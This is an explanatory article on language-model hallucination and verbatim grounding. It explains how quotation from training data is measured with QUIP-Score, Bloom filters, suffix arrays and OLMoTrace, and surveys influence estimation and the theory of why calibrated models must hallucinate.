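# Grounding and hallucination in language models: does quoting training data reduce fabricated answers?

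## What grounding and hallucination mean

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece by what tends to follow the words before it. These models answer questions fluently, but some of their answers are made up, such as a wrong birthday, a thesis that nobody wrote, or a description of a bookshop that does not exist. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. Grounding is a family of remedies that tie a model's output to text people can inspect. In its strictest form, the output repeats text verbatim from the model's training documents, such as Wikipedia articles. Whether this reduces made-up answers is partly an experimental question and partly a question of definition, because researchers use both "grounding" and "hallucination" in different senses.

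### How a model learns, and why it invents

A language model first learns to predict words from a large body of text called its pre-training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 3.2 billion documents. The training program splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next token slightly more likely. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of the field, also describes the training objective as predicting the next token from the context before it.

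After training, a language model keeps its parameters but not the documents it was trained on. It can recite some passages, but for most subjects it has only patterns. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with birthdays. Every sentence that gives someone's birthday strengthens the pattern of putting a date after "X's birthday is", but only sentences about a particular person strengthen that person's date, and there may be one or none. The model has still learned to put a date there, so it supplies one. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn.

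The same mechanism lets a model write true sentences that no document contains, so new wording is not itself a defect and may well be the normal case. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo-2-32B's answers to moral questions back to its training data and found little verbatim overlap in any language. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in the final decision. Factual answers could overlap more, since moral dilemmas are perhaps where one would least expect copying.

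### Competing definitions of hallucination

When a model's statements are checked against the world, hallucinations are what Kalai and colleagues call "plausible falsehoods". The corresponding virtue is truthfulness. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a truthful system as one whose assertions are true, whatever the system may "believe". The paper uses "honesty" for a match between statement and belief.

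When output is checked against a document that the user supplies, a hallucination is anything in the output that the document does not support. This usage comes from work on automatic summaries and rests on a distinction between faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, and factuality, which is agreement with the world. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues first stated the distinction in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). They had four models of the time write a one-sentence summary of each of 500 BBC articles, and asked annotators to mark every span that the article did not support. A span that garbles material from the article is an intrinsic hallucination, and one that brings in material from elsewhere is extrinsic. More than 70% of the models' summaries contained at least one hallucination of either kind.

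Some of this unsupported material was correct. One machine summary that the paper discusses placed a London mayoral election in 2016, which is the right year but appears nowhere in the article, so the detail is factual but unfaithful. The same summary named the candidate as "Zac Goldwin", who does not exist. The journalists' own summaries were no more faithful than the machines', as 76.9% contained something that the article did not support, presumably because the reporters already knew it. But over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, which is why grounding is appealing.

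In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for defining a hallucination as a statement without a source in the training data or the user's input, regardless of whether it is true. In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked, after the Paris Games, about the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo, 2021. The answer is false, but it agrees with the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. They do count the answer "Paris" when a user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the Games took place according to the document. Fabrication is a hallucination with no basis in the training data. Their example is a model's description of a Hong Kong bookshop named Storyhouse, the source of the bookshop example above.

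This last definition can be applied without settling what is true, but it requires knowing what the training data contains. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) separates hallucination from factuality in the same way, and notes that for popular question sets such as TriviaQA and SimpleQA, nobody has generally established that the pre-training data contains the answers.

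Researchers do not agree on what counts as hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They would reserve the word for confident errors, which would exclude hedged guesses and abstention (declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know"). Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that one should separate hallucination from uncertainty, and 4 had done so in their own work. A related term is calibration, the agreement between the probabilities that a model gives to statements and how often those statements are true. Because definitions of hallucination differ, a method can lower the rate under one definition without changing it under another.

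### Quotation, support and influence

"Grounding" has a similar spread. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, asked models to quote from their pre-training data, and they adopt a deliberately narrow sense: text has grounding in a corpus, meaning a fixed collection of texts that one can search, only if it is an exact quotation from that corpus. A clearer name for this property is verbatim grounding. Their measure of it, the QUIP-Score, is the share of an output's 25-character sequences that occur in the chosen corpus. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, write an all-or-nothing version as a function of a stretch of output *z* and a source *s*:

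v(z, s) = 1 if *z* appears word for word within *s*, and 0 otherwise.

Nothing in this function refers to what the words mean, or to how the model came to produce them.

Attribution links a statement to a document that supports its meaning. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test for this that later work has taken up. A passage P supports a statement S if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to P, S", even if the wording of S differs from that of P. In the paper's example, a Wikipedia passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. The passage supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, although it doesn't mention his age. The test deliberately leaves out truth. It takes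 the source as given, so assessing factuality would require a separate judgement of the source's quality. Many systems obtain their supporting passages by retrieval, which means they fetch documents when a user asks a question and give them to the model to answer from.

Influence is the causal effect of a training document on the model's output, and it can differ from support. A page that states which country a college is in supports the model's answer, but other pages may have influenced that answer more. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested this on a model with 8 billion parameters. They gave the trained model one more training step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Plain keyword search was the better way to find passages that state a fact, but those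 were not necessarily the passages that raised that probability most. Some influential passages only strengthened the model's expectations about a name or a type of relation. The gap between influence and support narrowed as models and their training data grew.

A word-for-word match therefore does not show that the matched text supports the model's answer or influenced it. Liu and colleagues give this warning about their own tool, OLMoTrace, which finds exact matches between OLMo's output and its training data within seconds.

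### From quoted to sourced, and from sourced to true

Weller and colleagues start from the premise that "anything quoted is grounded and not hallucinated". If a hallucination is a statement without a source, this is true almost by definition. But their stated aim is to reduce false information, and for that the argument has to assume both that a quotation has a source and that what has a source is true.

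A long, exact quotation from a source can safely be treated as supported by it, but short matches are less reliable because a model can join fragments into a sentence that nobody wrote. One of the four models that Maynez and colleagues tested had a mechanism for copying words out of the article. It added outside material less often than the others, in 63.3% of its summaries, but it garbled the article's own material about as often, in 19.9% of summaries compared with 16.9% to 19.1% for the others. In one summary, it wrote that a UKIP leader named Goldsmith had become mayor of London. The article was about a Conservative who had won his party's nomination, and it mentioned UKIP only because he hoped for its supporters' votes.

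Whether a sourced answer is true depends on the corpus. Kalai and colleagues observe that if the training data contains only valid statements, no factual error can be grounded in it. Real corpora also contain false statements, such as the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Evans and colleagues give this as an example of the misconceptions that GPT-3, a model from 2020, would repeat. False answers that a model gives because they are common in human text are called imitative falsehoods. Weller and colleagues reduce the risk by working with Wikipedia, the medical articles in PubMed and the US tax code, but they concede that grounded text need not be correct. When they asked a 2023 version of the model GPT-J to complete Smokey Bear's slogan about forest fires, the prompt that called for Wikipedia produced an explanation that used more of Wikipedia's wording but gave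 the wrong answer, "Only you can remember".

Quotation and truth can in fact combine in all four ways.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Quoted** | "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair" | Drinking Red Bull gives you "wings" |
| **Not quoted** | George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out | Adam Kalai's dissertation has the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" |

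OLMo produced the Space Needle sentence, and Liu and colleagues found it word for word in the training data. Harrison's age can be worked out from the Wikipedia passage but isn't stated there. The sentence about his age may appear in another text, so "not quoted" always means not quoted from a particular text. ChatGPT produced the dissertation title in May 2025, and DeepSeek and Llama models gave Kalai and colleagues different titles that were also wrong.

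The answer about Red Bull and wings is the most instructive of the four. It comes from GopherCite, a system that Menick, Trebacz and colleagues describe in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). GopherCite backs each answer with an exact quotation, here from a web page rather than from pre-training data. The page accurately gives the company's slogan, "it gives you wings", but the answer repeats "wings" as fact, so it is false even though its source is accurate. Menick and colleagues found the same gap between support and truth on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers to be both plausible and supported by the quotation, but in a separate assessment of the answers without their quotations, only 22.4% were truthful.

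Part of the explanation is that not every true statement has been written down. If no page denies that Red Bull makes wings grow, a model has nothing to quote in support of the true answer. GopherCite correctly answered a question about how much of the brain people use because there are articles debunking the 10% myth. The paper also gives the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", a true statement that no short quotation is likely to support.

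The table also has no category for a true quotation that fails to answer the question. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had GPT-4 answer in quotations from supplied sources. When asked whether two films had directors from the same country, it gave four accurate quotations about the films and the directors' nationalities. A reader could work out from them that the answer was no, but GPT-4 didn't state it. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that do and quoted a page to support this, but gave no reason.

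### Why quotation appeals even without better accuracy

Quotations are quicker to check than paraphrases. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin timed 31 paid annotators as they decided whether the cited sources supported each sentence of an answer. Rewording the quotations raised the time by over 40%, and some freer answers took up to three times as long. Readers of a paraphrase must check the rewording as well as whether anything was taken out of context. People seem to value being able to check answers easily. In a survey of 200 people by the same researchers, users preferred search engines to models without citations for high-stakes questions, partly because a search engine shows where its information comes from.

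The annotators, however, timed verification, and a statement is verifiable when a reader can easily establish that its source supports it. A sentence copied from a mistaken page can be verified as quickly as one copied from an accurate page. The annotators also had each source in front of them, whereas a model that quotes from its pre-training data does not tell the reader where the quotation came from. A high QUIP-Score shows that much of the wording occurs somewhere in Wikipedia, but Weller and colleagues do not try to identify the article, so the reader has to find it before the quotation saves any time.

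## How quotation from training data is measured

To measure quotation, a program has to look up pieces of a model's output in a corpus of billions or trillions of words. QUIP-Score and OLMoTrace both rely on exact matches. QUIP-Score reports one number and discards the location of each match, while OLMoTrace keeps the locations but needs an index that takes up far more storage.

### QUIP-Score step by step

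Weller and colleagues slide a window of 25 characters along the output, one character at a time, so an output of L characters yields L − 24 overlapping sequences. They look up each sequence in the corpus and take the share that occurs there. For an output *Y* with sequences g₁ to g_N and a corpus *C*:

QUIP(Y; C) = [1_C(g₁) + 1_C(g₂) + … + 1_C(g_N)] / N

Here 1_C(g) is 1 if the sequence g occurs in *C* and 0 otherwise. The score for a set of answers is the average of their separate scores, so a short answer counts as much as a long one.

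Twenty-five characters is about five English words. The researchers count characters because different models split the same text into different tokens. An output shorter than 25 characters contains no sequences to score, so the answer "1889" on its own has no score. For trivia questions with short answers, they therefore asked the model to add an explanation and scored only the explanation.

Suppose that a corpus contains the sentence "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889." and a model writes 1887 instead. The sentence has 39 characters and therefore 15 sequences. Only the last two of these reach the wrong digit. The other 13 match, so the false sentence scores 87%. True sentences can score much lower if the corpus contains nothing else that matches:

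| What the model writes | True? | Matching sequences | QUIP-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889. | Yes | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1887. | No | 13 of 15 | 87% |
| The Eiffel tower was completed in 1889. | Yes | 3 of 15 | 20% |
| The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1889. | Yes | 0 of 14 | 0% |

A changed character prevents a match in every sequence that includes it, so the penalty depends on where the change falls, not on its effect on the meaning. A lowercase "t" in the middle of the sentence removes 12 matches, while a wrong year at the end removes two. In a longer text, one error barely lowers the score. One wrong digit in a 500-character quotation affects at most 25 of its 476 sequences, which leaves a score of about 95%.

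For comparison, Weller and colleagues scored 1,000 Wikipedia pages and 1,000 documents from the Pile, a large open training corpus, against Wikipedia. The Wikipedia pages averaged 99.9%, missing 100% only because one page was shorter than the window. The Pile documents averaged 17.0%, so text that nobody meant as a quotation can still score well above zero. But the Pile includes Wikipedia, so a few of the sampled documents may have been Wikipedia pages, and the baseline for other text may be somewhat lower.

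They also read 50 model answers from each of four QUIP-Score bands. In the band above 75%, they judged 52% of the answers to be entirely or almost entirely quotation and the rest to be mostly quotation. In the 25% to 50% band, they still judged 84% to be mostly quotation. An answer with a middling score can therefore contain a lot of quotation, which fits their description of QUIP-Score as a "lower bound" on quoting. Hallucinations were also rarer in the higher bands.

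### Bloom filters and their errors

The same researchers estimate that an ordinary lookup table of every 25-character sequence in Wikipedia would take about 1.5 terabytes of memory. They instead use a Bloom filter, which is much smaller because it does not store the text. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a sequence, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a sequence, the program computes its positions the same way and checks those bits. The corpus does not contain the sequence if any of them is 0, and probably does if they are all 1.

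A false positive occurs when other sequences have set all the bits checked for a sequence that was never added. If a filter holds *n* sequences in *m* bits and uses *k* hash functions, the chance of a false positive is about (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k. With ten hash functions and 14 bits per sequence, as in the Wikipedia filter, the chance is roughly one in a thousand. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023), the source of QUIP-Score's filter, reports the same rate for its filter of the Pile. At this rate, false positives should raise a QUIP-Score by about a tenth of a percentage point at most, which is too little to matter. False negatives cannot occur, since adding a sequence never turns a bit back to 0. In a trial with 100 million sequences, the filter used about one seventieth of the memory of an ordinary table.

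Marone and Van Durme wanted developers to publish such filters so that outsiders could check whether a text was in a model's training data. Their own design is sparser than the one behind QUIP-Score. They cut the Pile into non-overlapping 50-character pieces and store only those, which takes 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the corpus's size. Any copied passage of at least 99 characters must contain one whole piece. When matches occur exactly 50 characters apart, the program joins them into a longer passage, although the filter cannot confirm that the pieces appeared in that order in any document. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes an open model for writing code, uses a filter of this design as a quick first check for copied code and a full search index to follow up.

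QUIP-Score requires a filter that holds every overlapping sequence. If the filter held only every 25th sequence, a page copied from Wikipedia would score about 4% instead of nearly 100%. But Marone and Van Durme point out that publishing the denser filter can expose private data, because an attacker can rebuild a document by guessing one more character at a time and checking each guess against the filter.

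Longer sequences are more distinctive. In a large part of the Pile, 79% of 10-character sequences also occurred elsewhere, compared with 7.5% of 25-character sequences and 1.6% of 50-character ones. A single 25-character match is therefore weaker evidence of a particular source than a 50-character one.

### Suffix arrays

To show where a match comes from, which a Bloom filter cannot do, OLMoTrace uses the search engine from *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024). The engine is built on a suffix array, a list of every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The paper's example is the string "aabaca". The stretches that run from each letter to the end are, in alphabetical order, "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". Counting from 0, they start at positions 5, 0, 1, 3, 2 and 4, and that list of numbers is the suffix array.

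All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. To count the letter "a", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it, a block of four entries. Because the list is in order, each comparison halves the part left to search, so a corpus of a trillion tokens takes about 40 comparisons. The index needs seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the list. It returns a count in under 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is.

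OLMoTrace can find the longest match from any point in a response with a single search, because even a failed search shows where the string would fall in alphabetical order. For example, "abb" does not occur in "aabaca", but it would fall between the suffixes "abaca" and "aca". The longest beginning of "abb" that does occur must also begin one of those two neighbours, and here it is "ab".

The same engine can be used to estimate roughly how long a match must be to be remarkable. *Infini-gram* indexed 360 billion tokens of the Pile and compared them with human-written documents kept out of the index. At a typical token in those documents, the longest run of preceding text that also occurred in the index was six tokens. Matches of around five words are therefore normal in text that nobody copied, at least when the corpus is this large. Overlap also depends on how a model picks its words. When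 Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, always took the most probable next token, its output had longer matches than human text did.

### The five steps of OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace searches all the training data of a model, which for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct is 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues describe five steps:

1. OLMoTrace finds every maximal matching span, meaning a stretch of the response that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer such stretch. A span may not run past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end in the middle of a word.
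2. It keeps the rarest spans. For each span, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in the training data, which gives a low number for spans that are long or contain unusual words. It keeps the lowest-scoring spans, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the response, or about 23 spans for a typical answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span, and takes a random sample if there are more.
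4. It merges overlapping spans into one highlighted passage, and merges extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives more weight to rare shared words, using the user's prompt and the whole response as the query.

The first three steps, which do most of the processing, took 4.46 seconds on average across 98 conversations with responses averaging 458 tokens. They ran on an ordinary cloud server without graphics processors but with 40 terabytes of fast disk.

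The displayed documents were often only loosely related to the conversation. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate them from 0, for a different topic, to 3, for a direct match with what the user probably wanted. The top-ranked document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. Only 55% of the top five scored 2 or more, meaning they were at least on the right topic. A human annotator who rated an earlier version gave similar scores, 1.90 and 1.43. These ratings concern topic alone, so a document that contradicts the response could still get a 3.

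### What exact matching misses

A paraphrase, such as "finished" for "completed" in the table above, can be fully supported by the corpus and still score zero. Weller and colleagues considered extending their measure to paraphrases but left this for later work, partly because search systems that look for similar meaning still rank similar wording higher.

In computer code, changing one variable name can break a long exact match into many short ones, because the variable may appear on every other line. Models often rename variables and functions to fit the user's program. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, distinguish verbatim copies from renamed ones, which keep the structure of the code but change these names. They call exact-match search "highly sensitive to noise" and cite OLMoTrace as an example, though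 they do not include it in their experiments.

Researchers tested two methods for matching code even when names in it have been changed. To simulate renaming, they gave each frequent word in a code fragment a 20% chance of being replaced by a random string. The first method, an older plagiarism detector called Winnowing, compares fingerprints of five-character pieces, many of which survive between the changed names. Winnowing is too slow for billions of files, so the second method uses it only to rank 100 candidates. A trained model picks these candidates by converting code into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together for similar code. In a search for renamed fragments among 100,000 snippets, the combination did as well as Winnowing alone on fragments of 30 tokens and beat it by up to 5.4% on fragments of 60 tokens or more. A similar method could presumably be built for prose, but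 a looser match is weaker evidence of quotation.

Paraphrase makes QUIP-Score too low, but matching short fragments can make it too high, because the fragments of one sentence can come from different documents. Suppose the corpus also contains the true sentence "The old water tower was completed in 1887." The two sequences that did not match in the Eiffel Tower example, "wer was completed in 1887" and "er was completed in 1887.", now do. The false sentence about the Eiffel Tower then scores 100%, even though no document contains it and both of its sources are accurate.

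OLMoTrace is less exposed to this problem because a user can open the documents and see that they are about different towers. But it merges overlapping spans before highlighting them, so a sentence assembled from two sources could still appear as one unbroken match. It also splits a quotation of several sentences into separate spans. The length of the longest match in a single document would distinguish one long quotation from many fragments better than either the score or the highlighting.

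Quotation measures ignore the context of the matched text, even when the match is long. If a page of common errors lists the sentence "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1887", a model that repeats it gets a perfect quotation score. Liu and colleagues make the same point about OLMoTrace and advise users to open the document and check the website it came from, since some sources are unreliable.

The most basic limitation is that most developers do not publish their training data. Weller and colleagues tested several OpenAI models without knowing which version of Wikipedia, if any, was in the data. They argue that this makes little difference because most of Wikipedia changes slowly. They also got similar results with GPT-J, whose training data is public. Their argument is reasonable for comparing two prompts on the same model. But for a closed model, the score strictly measures overlap with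 Wikipedia, not quotation from its pre-training data. It also omits any text the model may have copied from other sources. Scores against different corpora are not comparable, since a larger corpus contains more phrases to match.

### Text match and causal influence

Liu and colleagues warn that a match in OLMoTrace does not show that the matching text influenced the model's answer or supports it. They nevertheless justify searching for matches by the heuristic that similar documents are likely to be influential. In one of their examples, OLMo solved a competition math problem, and one line of its working, which gives the number of ways to choose four things from ten as 210, appears word for word in the training data. The match would look the same whether OLMo recalled that line or calculated it.

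The direct test of influence is to remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. As this is too expensive for large models, researchers usually estimate the effect from gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a piece of text pushes the model's parameters during training. For a training document *d* and a question with its answer *q*, most methods calculate some version of

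influence(d, q) ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

where *L* is the model's prediction error, ∇L is its gradient and *H* describes how the error curves as the parameters change. The result is high when learning from *d* would push the parameters in the direction that makes the answer more probable.

In the comparison described earlier, Chang and colleagues used BM25 for keyword search and TrackStar to estimate influence. Each method ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for each of 5,415 facts. To score the rankings, the researchers divided 1 by the rank of the first sentence that stated the fact, then averaged the results over all the facts. BM25 scored higher, at 0.592 to TrackStar's 0.365. But in their test with one extra training step, BM25's top ten sentences raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.41 percentage points each, while TrackStar's raised it by 0.90. Sentences already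 labelled as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52.

Some of the passages TrackStar ranks highly are easy to explain. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, its top passage from the model's training data was about a different man named Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. The name alone makes an Ethiopian city more likely. However, the extra training step is an imperfect test because a model that has already learned a fact well improves little from another sentence stating it. The step may therefore understate what such sentences contributed earlier in training.

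Later studies removed training documents and retrained the models. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three existing models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, training them further on a small set of examples. In one test, the examples that stated a fact shared much of their wording with the question. For the largest model, BM25 ranked 87% of these examples in its top 50, while an influence method called LESS ranked only 4% of them there. Yet when the researchers removed each method's top ten examples and retrained, the model answered correctly less often without LESS's choices (29%) than without BM25's (39%).

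Their other test traced errors to training examples. They altered some of the examples so that, for instance, the cheese caciocavallo came from Canada instead of Italy. One of the models then answered a question that was not in its training data by placing the death of Pietro Ferrero, an Italian, in Canada. The altered examples that caused this error share little wording with the question, and BM25 found fewer of them than most of the influence methods did. After the examples BM25 had selected were removed, the largest model still gave the false answers in 27% of cases, compared with 1% for the best influence method. Another influence method did worse than BM25, at 33%, so estimates of influence can also be wrong.

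The most recent of these studies is also the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a model's answer comes from the documents that state it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 300 million parameters on about 1.56 million short examples, and chose 50 facts that it had learned in the process. Annotations in the data marked 11,522 examples as stating one of those facts. The researchers removed that number of examples in several different ways, and retrained each time:

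| How the researchers chose the 11,522 examples to remove | Share of the annotated examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| All the annotated examples | 100% | 9 points |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 points |
| Grad-Dot, a simple influence method | 8% | 7 points |
| EK-FAC, a more elaborate influence method | 17% | 30 points |
| EK-FAC with the researchers' changes | 28% | 46 points |

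Removing every example known to state the facts barely changed accuracy. Removing the examples chosen by the best influence method cut accuracy five times as much, even though most of the examples known to state the facts remained. This is partly because the method also chose examples that teach a general pattern, such as what sort of answer a question about someone's birthplace needs. Accuracy on other facts of the same types also fell by about 14 points, while accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed. The annotations may also have missed some examples that state the facts in other words.

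The documents that state a fact can still matter. Yu and colleagues also taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, which it could have learned only from the documents that stated them. BM25 found almost all of those documents, while the standard influence methods mostly failed until the researchers modified them. A text match is probably a better guide to influence for an arbitrary detail than for something a model could guess from a pattern. But these experiments fine-tuned small models, and repeating the removal test document by document for the pre-training of a large model would take too much compute.

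## What theory says about a model that only repeats its training data

A program that only printed sentences from an error-free corpus would never state a falsehood. Language models, however, learn to predict text they have not seen. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts well, in a sense they define, must make false statements at a certain minimum rate. A model that only repeats its training data can stay below this minimum, but it predicts badly and cannot answer many questions.

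### How much the training data leaves out

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule or other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. The inequality 572 < 120523 is different because a model can learn the rule behind it. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to get such facts wrong.

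Training data contains only some of the arbitrary facts that people write down. To estimate how often the next document will state a new one, Kalai and Vempala use the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which goes back to Alan Turing:

share of future facts that are new ≈ (facts that occur exactly once in the training data) / (documents in the training data)

A fact that occurs exactly once is a monofact, and the fraction on the right is the monofact rate.

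Suppose 1,000 documents state one fact each, with 200 facts appearing once (the monofacts) and 100 facts appearing eight times each. If we remove one document at random and treat it as new, its fact is missing from the other 999 only if it is a monofact. The chance of that is 20%, so about 20% of future documents should state a new fact. The formula divides by the 1,000 documents, not by the 300 different facts.

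### The lower bound

Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with the same probability, say one in a million, also have that average frequency in the kind of text it learned from. Calibration is a weaker requirement than accuracy, since even a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is

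hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and *s* describes how rare true statements are: there are at most e^(−s) of them for every false one. Miscalibration is 0 for a calibrated model and can't exceed 1. The model generates text without a prompt, and the proof also assumes that:

- each document states at most one fact;
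- the training data contains no false statements;
- false statements vastly outnumber true ones among all plausible statements;
- given the training data, all statements missing from it are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency, a condition called regularity;
- the documents are independent samples from a world that does not change.

In the example, a calibrated model has to allow for the 20% of future facts that are new. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple model that does so. It states a random fact from the training data 80% of the time, and otherwise picks at random from all the plausible statements missing from that data. If there are a million of those and 1,000 are true, 99.9% of its new statements are false, and its hallucination rate is just under 20%. This model also shows that no general lower bound on the hallucination rate could be much higher than the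 monofact rate.

With only 1,000 documents, however, the theorem guarantees very little, because at 99% confidence the last term is 0.196, which nearly cancels the 20% monofact rate. With a million documents and the same monofact rate, that term is 0.006, and the minimum is about 19% if true statements are rare enough.

### What a repeating model gives up

A model that states only facts from its training data assigns zero probability to all other statements, including every false one, so its hallucination rate is zero. This is consistent with the theorem because the model is badly calibrated. New facts make up 20% of future text but none of the model's output, so its miscalibration is at least 0.2, which is enough to cancel the monofact rate in the theorem's bound.

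Kalai and colleagues note that a model that reproduces random training documents makes no errors but fails at the basic task of pre-training, which is to match the probabilities of real text. Pre-training minimises a loss, the average of −log(probability) over real documents, and −log(probability) grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The repeating model assigns zero probability to any document outside its training data, so a single new document makes its loss infinite.

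They also explain why pre-training tends to produce calibration. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would lower the loss, so training could still improve the model. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, a 2023 model, fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

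A model cannot avoid hallucination just by being badly calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it outputs something absent from its training data. They prove that if true statements are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that innovates at all almost certainly hallucinates, whatever its calibration. A model that spreads its output over many new statements will mostly produce false ones, and one that concentrates on a single new statement has probably picked a false one, because nothing in the training data distinguishes the true ones. In an example with 1,300 true statements, 300 of them in the training data, at least 87% of the probability that any model gives to new statements goes to false ones, with 99% confidence.

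Kalai and Vempala count a paraphrase of a training document as repetition, because many documents can state the same fact. A model avoids hallucinating by keeping to the facts in its training data, and exact quotation is only one way to do that.

Repetition is less safe when a model has to answer questions. Kalai and colleagues extend the theory to prompts by judging each answer together with its question. Suppose the training data gives Mia Holdner's birthday as 4/1 and does not mention Jago Pere's (both names come from their examples). When a user asks for Pere's birthday, a repeating model can abstain, or it can reply that Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1, which is true but does not answer the user's question. If it replies only "4/1", it repeats a string from its training data and is almost certainly wrong.

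To avoid errors, the model therefore has to recognise which questions its sources answer and abstain on the rest. Kalai and colleagues describe such a system, a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. Because this system would never hallucinate, they reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. In their view, that is true only of base models, which have had pre-training but no further training. If users' questions followed the same pattern as the documents in the example, this system would abstain on about 20% of them. The share could be higher in practice, since people may well ask more often about things that are hard to find.

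### Why generating is at least as hard as judging

Kalai and colleagues derive the bound in a more general way, by comparing a model that generates statements with one that classifies them as valid or invalid. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid, with the same frequencies as in the training text, and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test. Its answer is "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, where *E* is the number of possible errors, and "invalid" otherwise. If *V* is the number of valid statements, then

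error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in the test − V/E − miscalibration

The test can misclassify a statement in two ways. An error can get a probability above 1/E, in which case the model generates it at least that often, or a valid statement can get a probability below 1/E. A calibrated model gives the statements below this threshold the same total probability as real text does. At most *V* of these statements are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/E, so valid statements make up at most V/E of the total and errors make up the rest. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up only half of the test.

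This version covers errors unrelated to rare facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, could spell the word out and correctly count one. Quoting training data would not have helped much here unless the data already contained the answer.

For arbitrary facts, the researchers prove a version of the earlier result that includes prompts and abstentions. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The new version also suits birthdays better. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so the term for the rarity of true statements in Kalai and Vempala's bound is 300/364 at 99% confidence, or 82 percentage points, which makes that bound useless. The corresponding term in the newer bound is 2/364, or about half a point. However,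 the newer bound needs more data, because its sampling term falls to half a point only at about a billion examples.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Further training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most.

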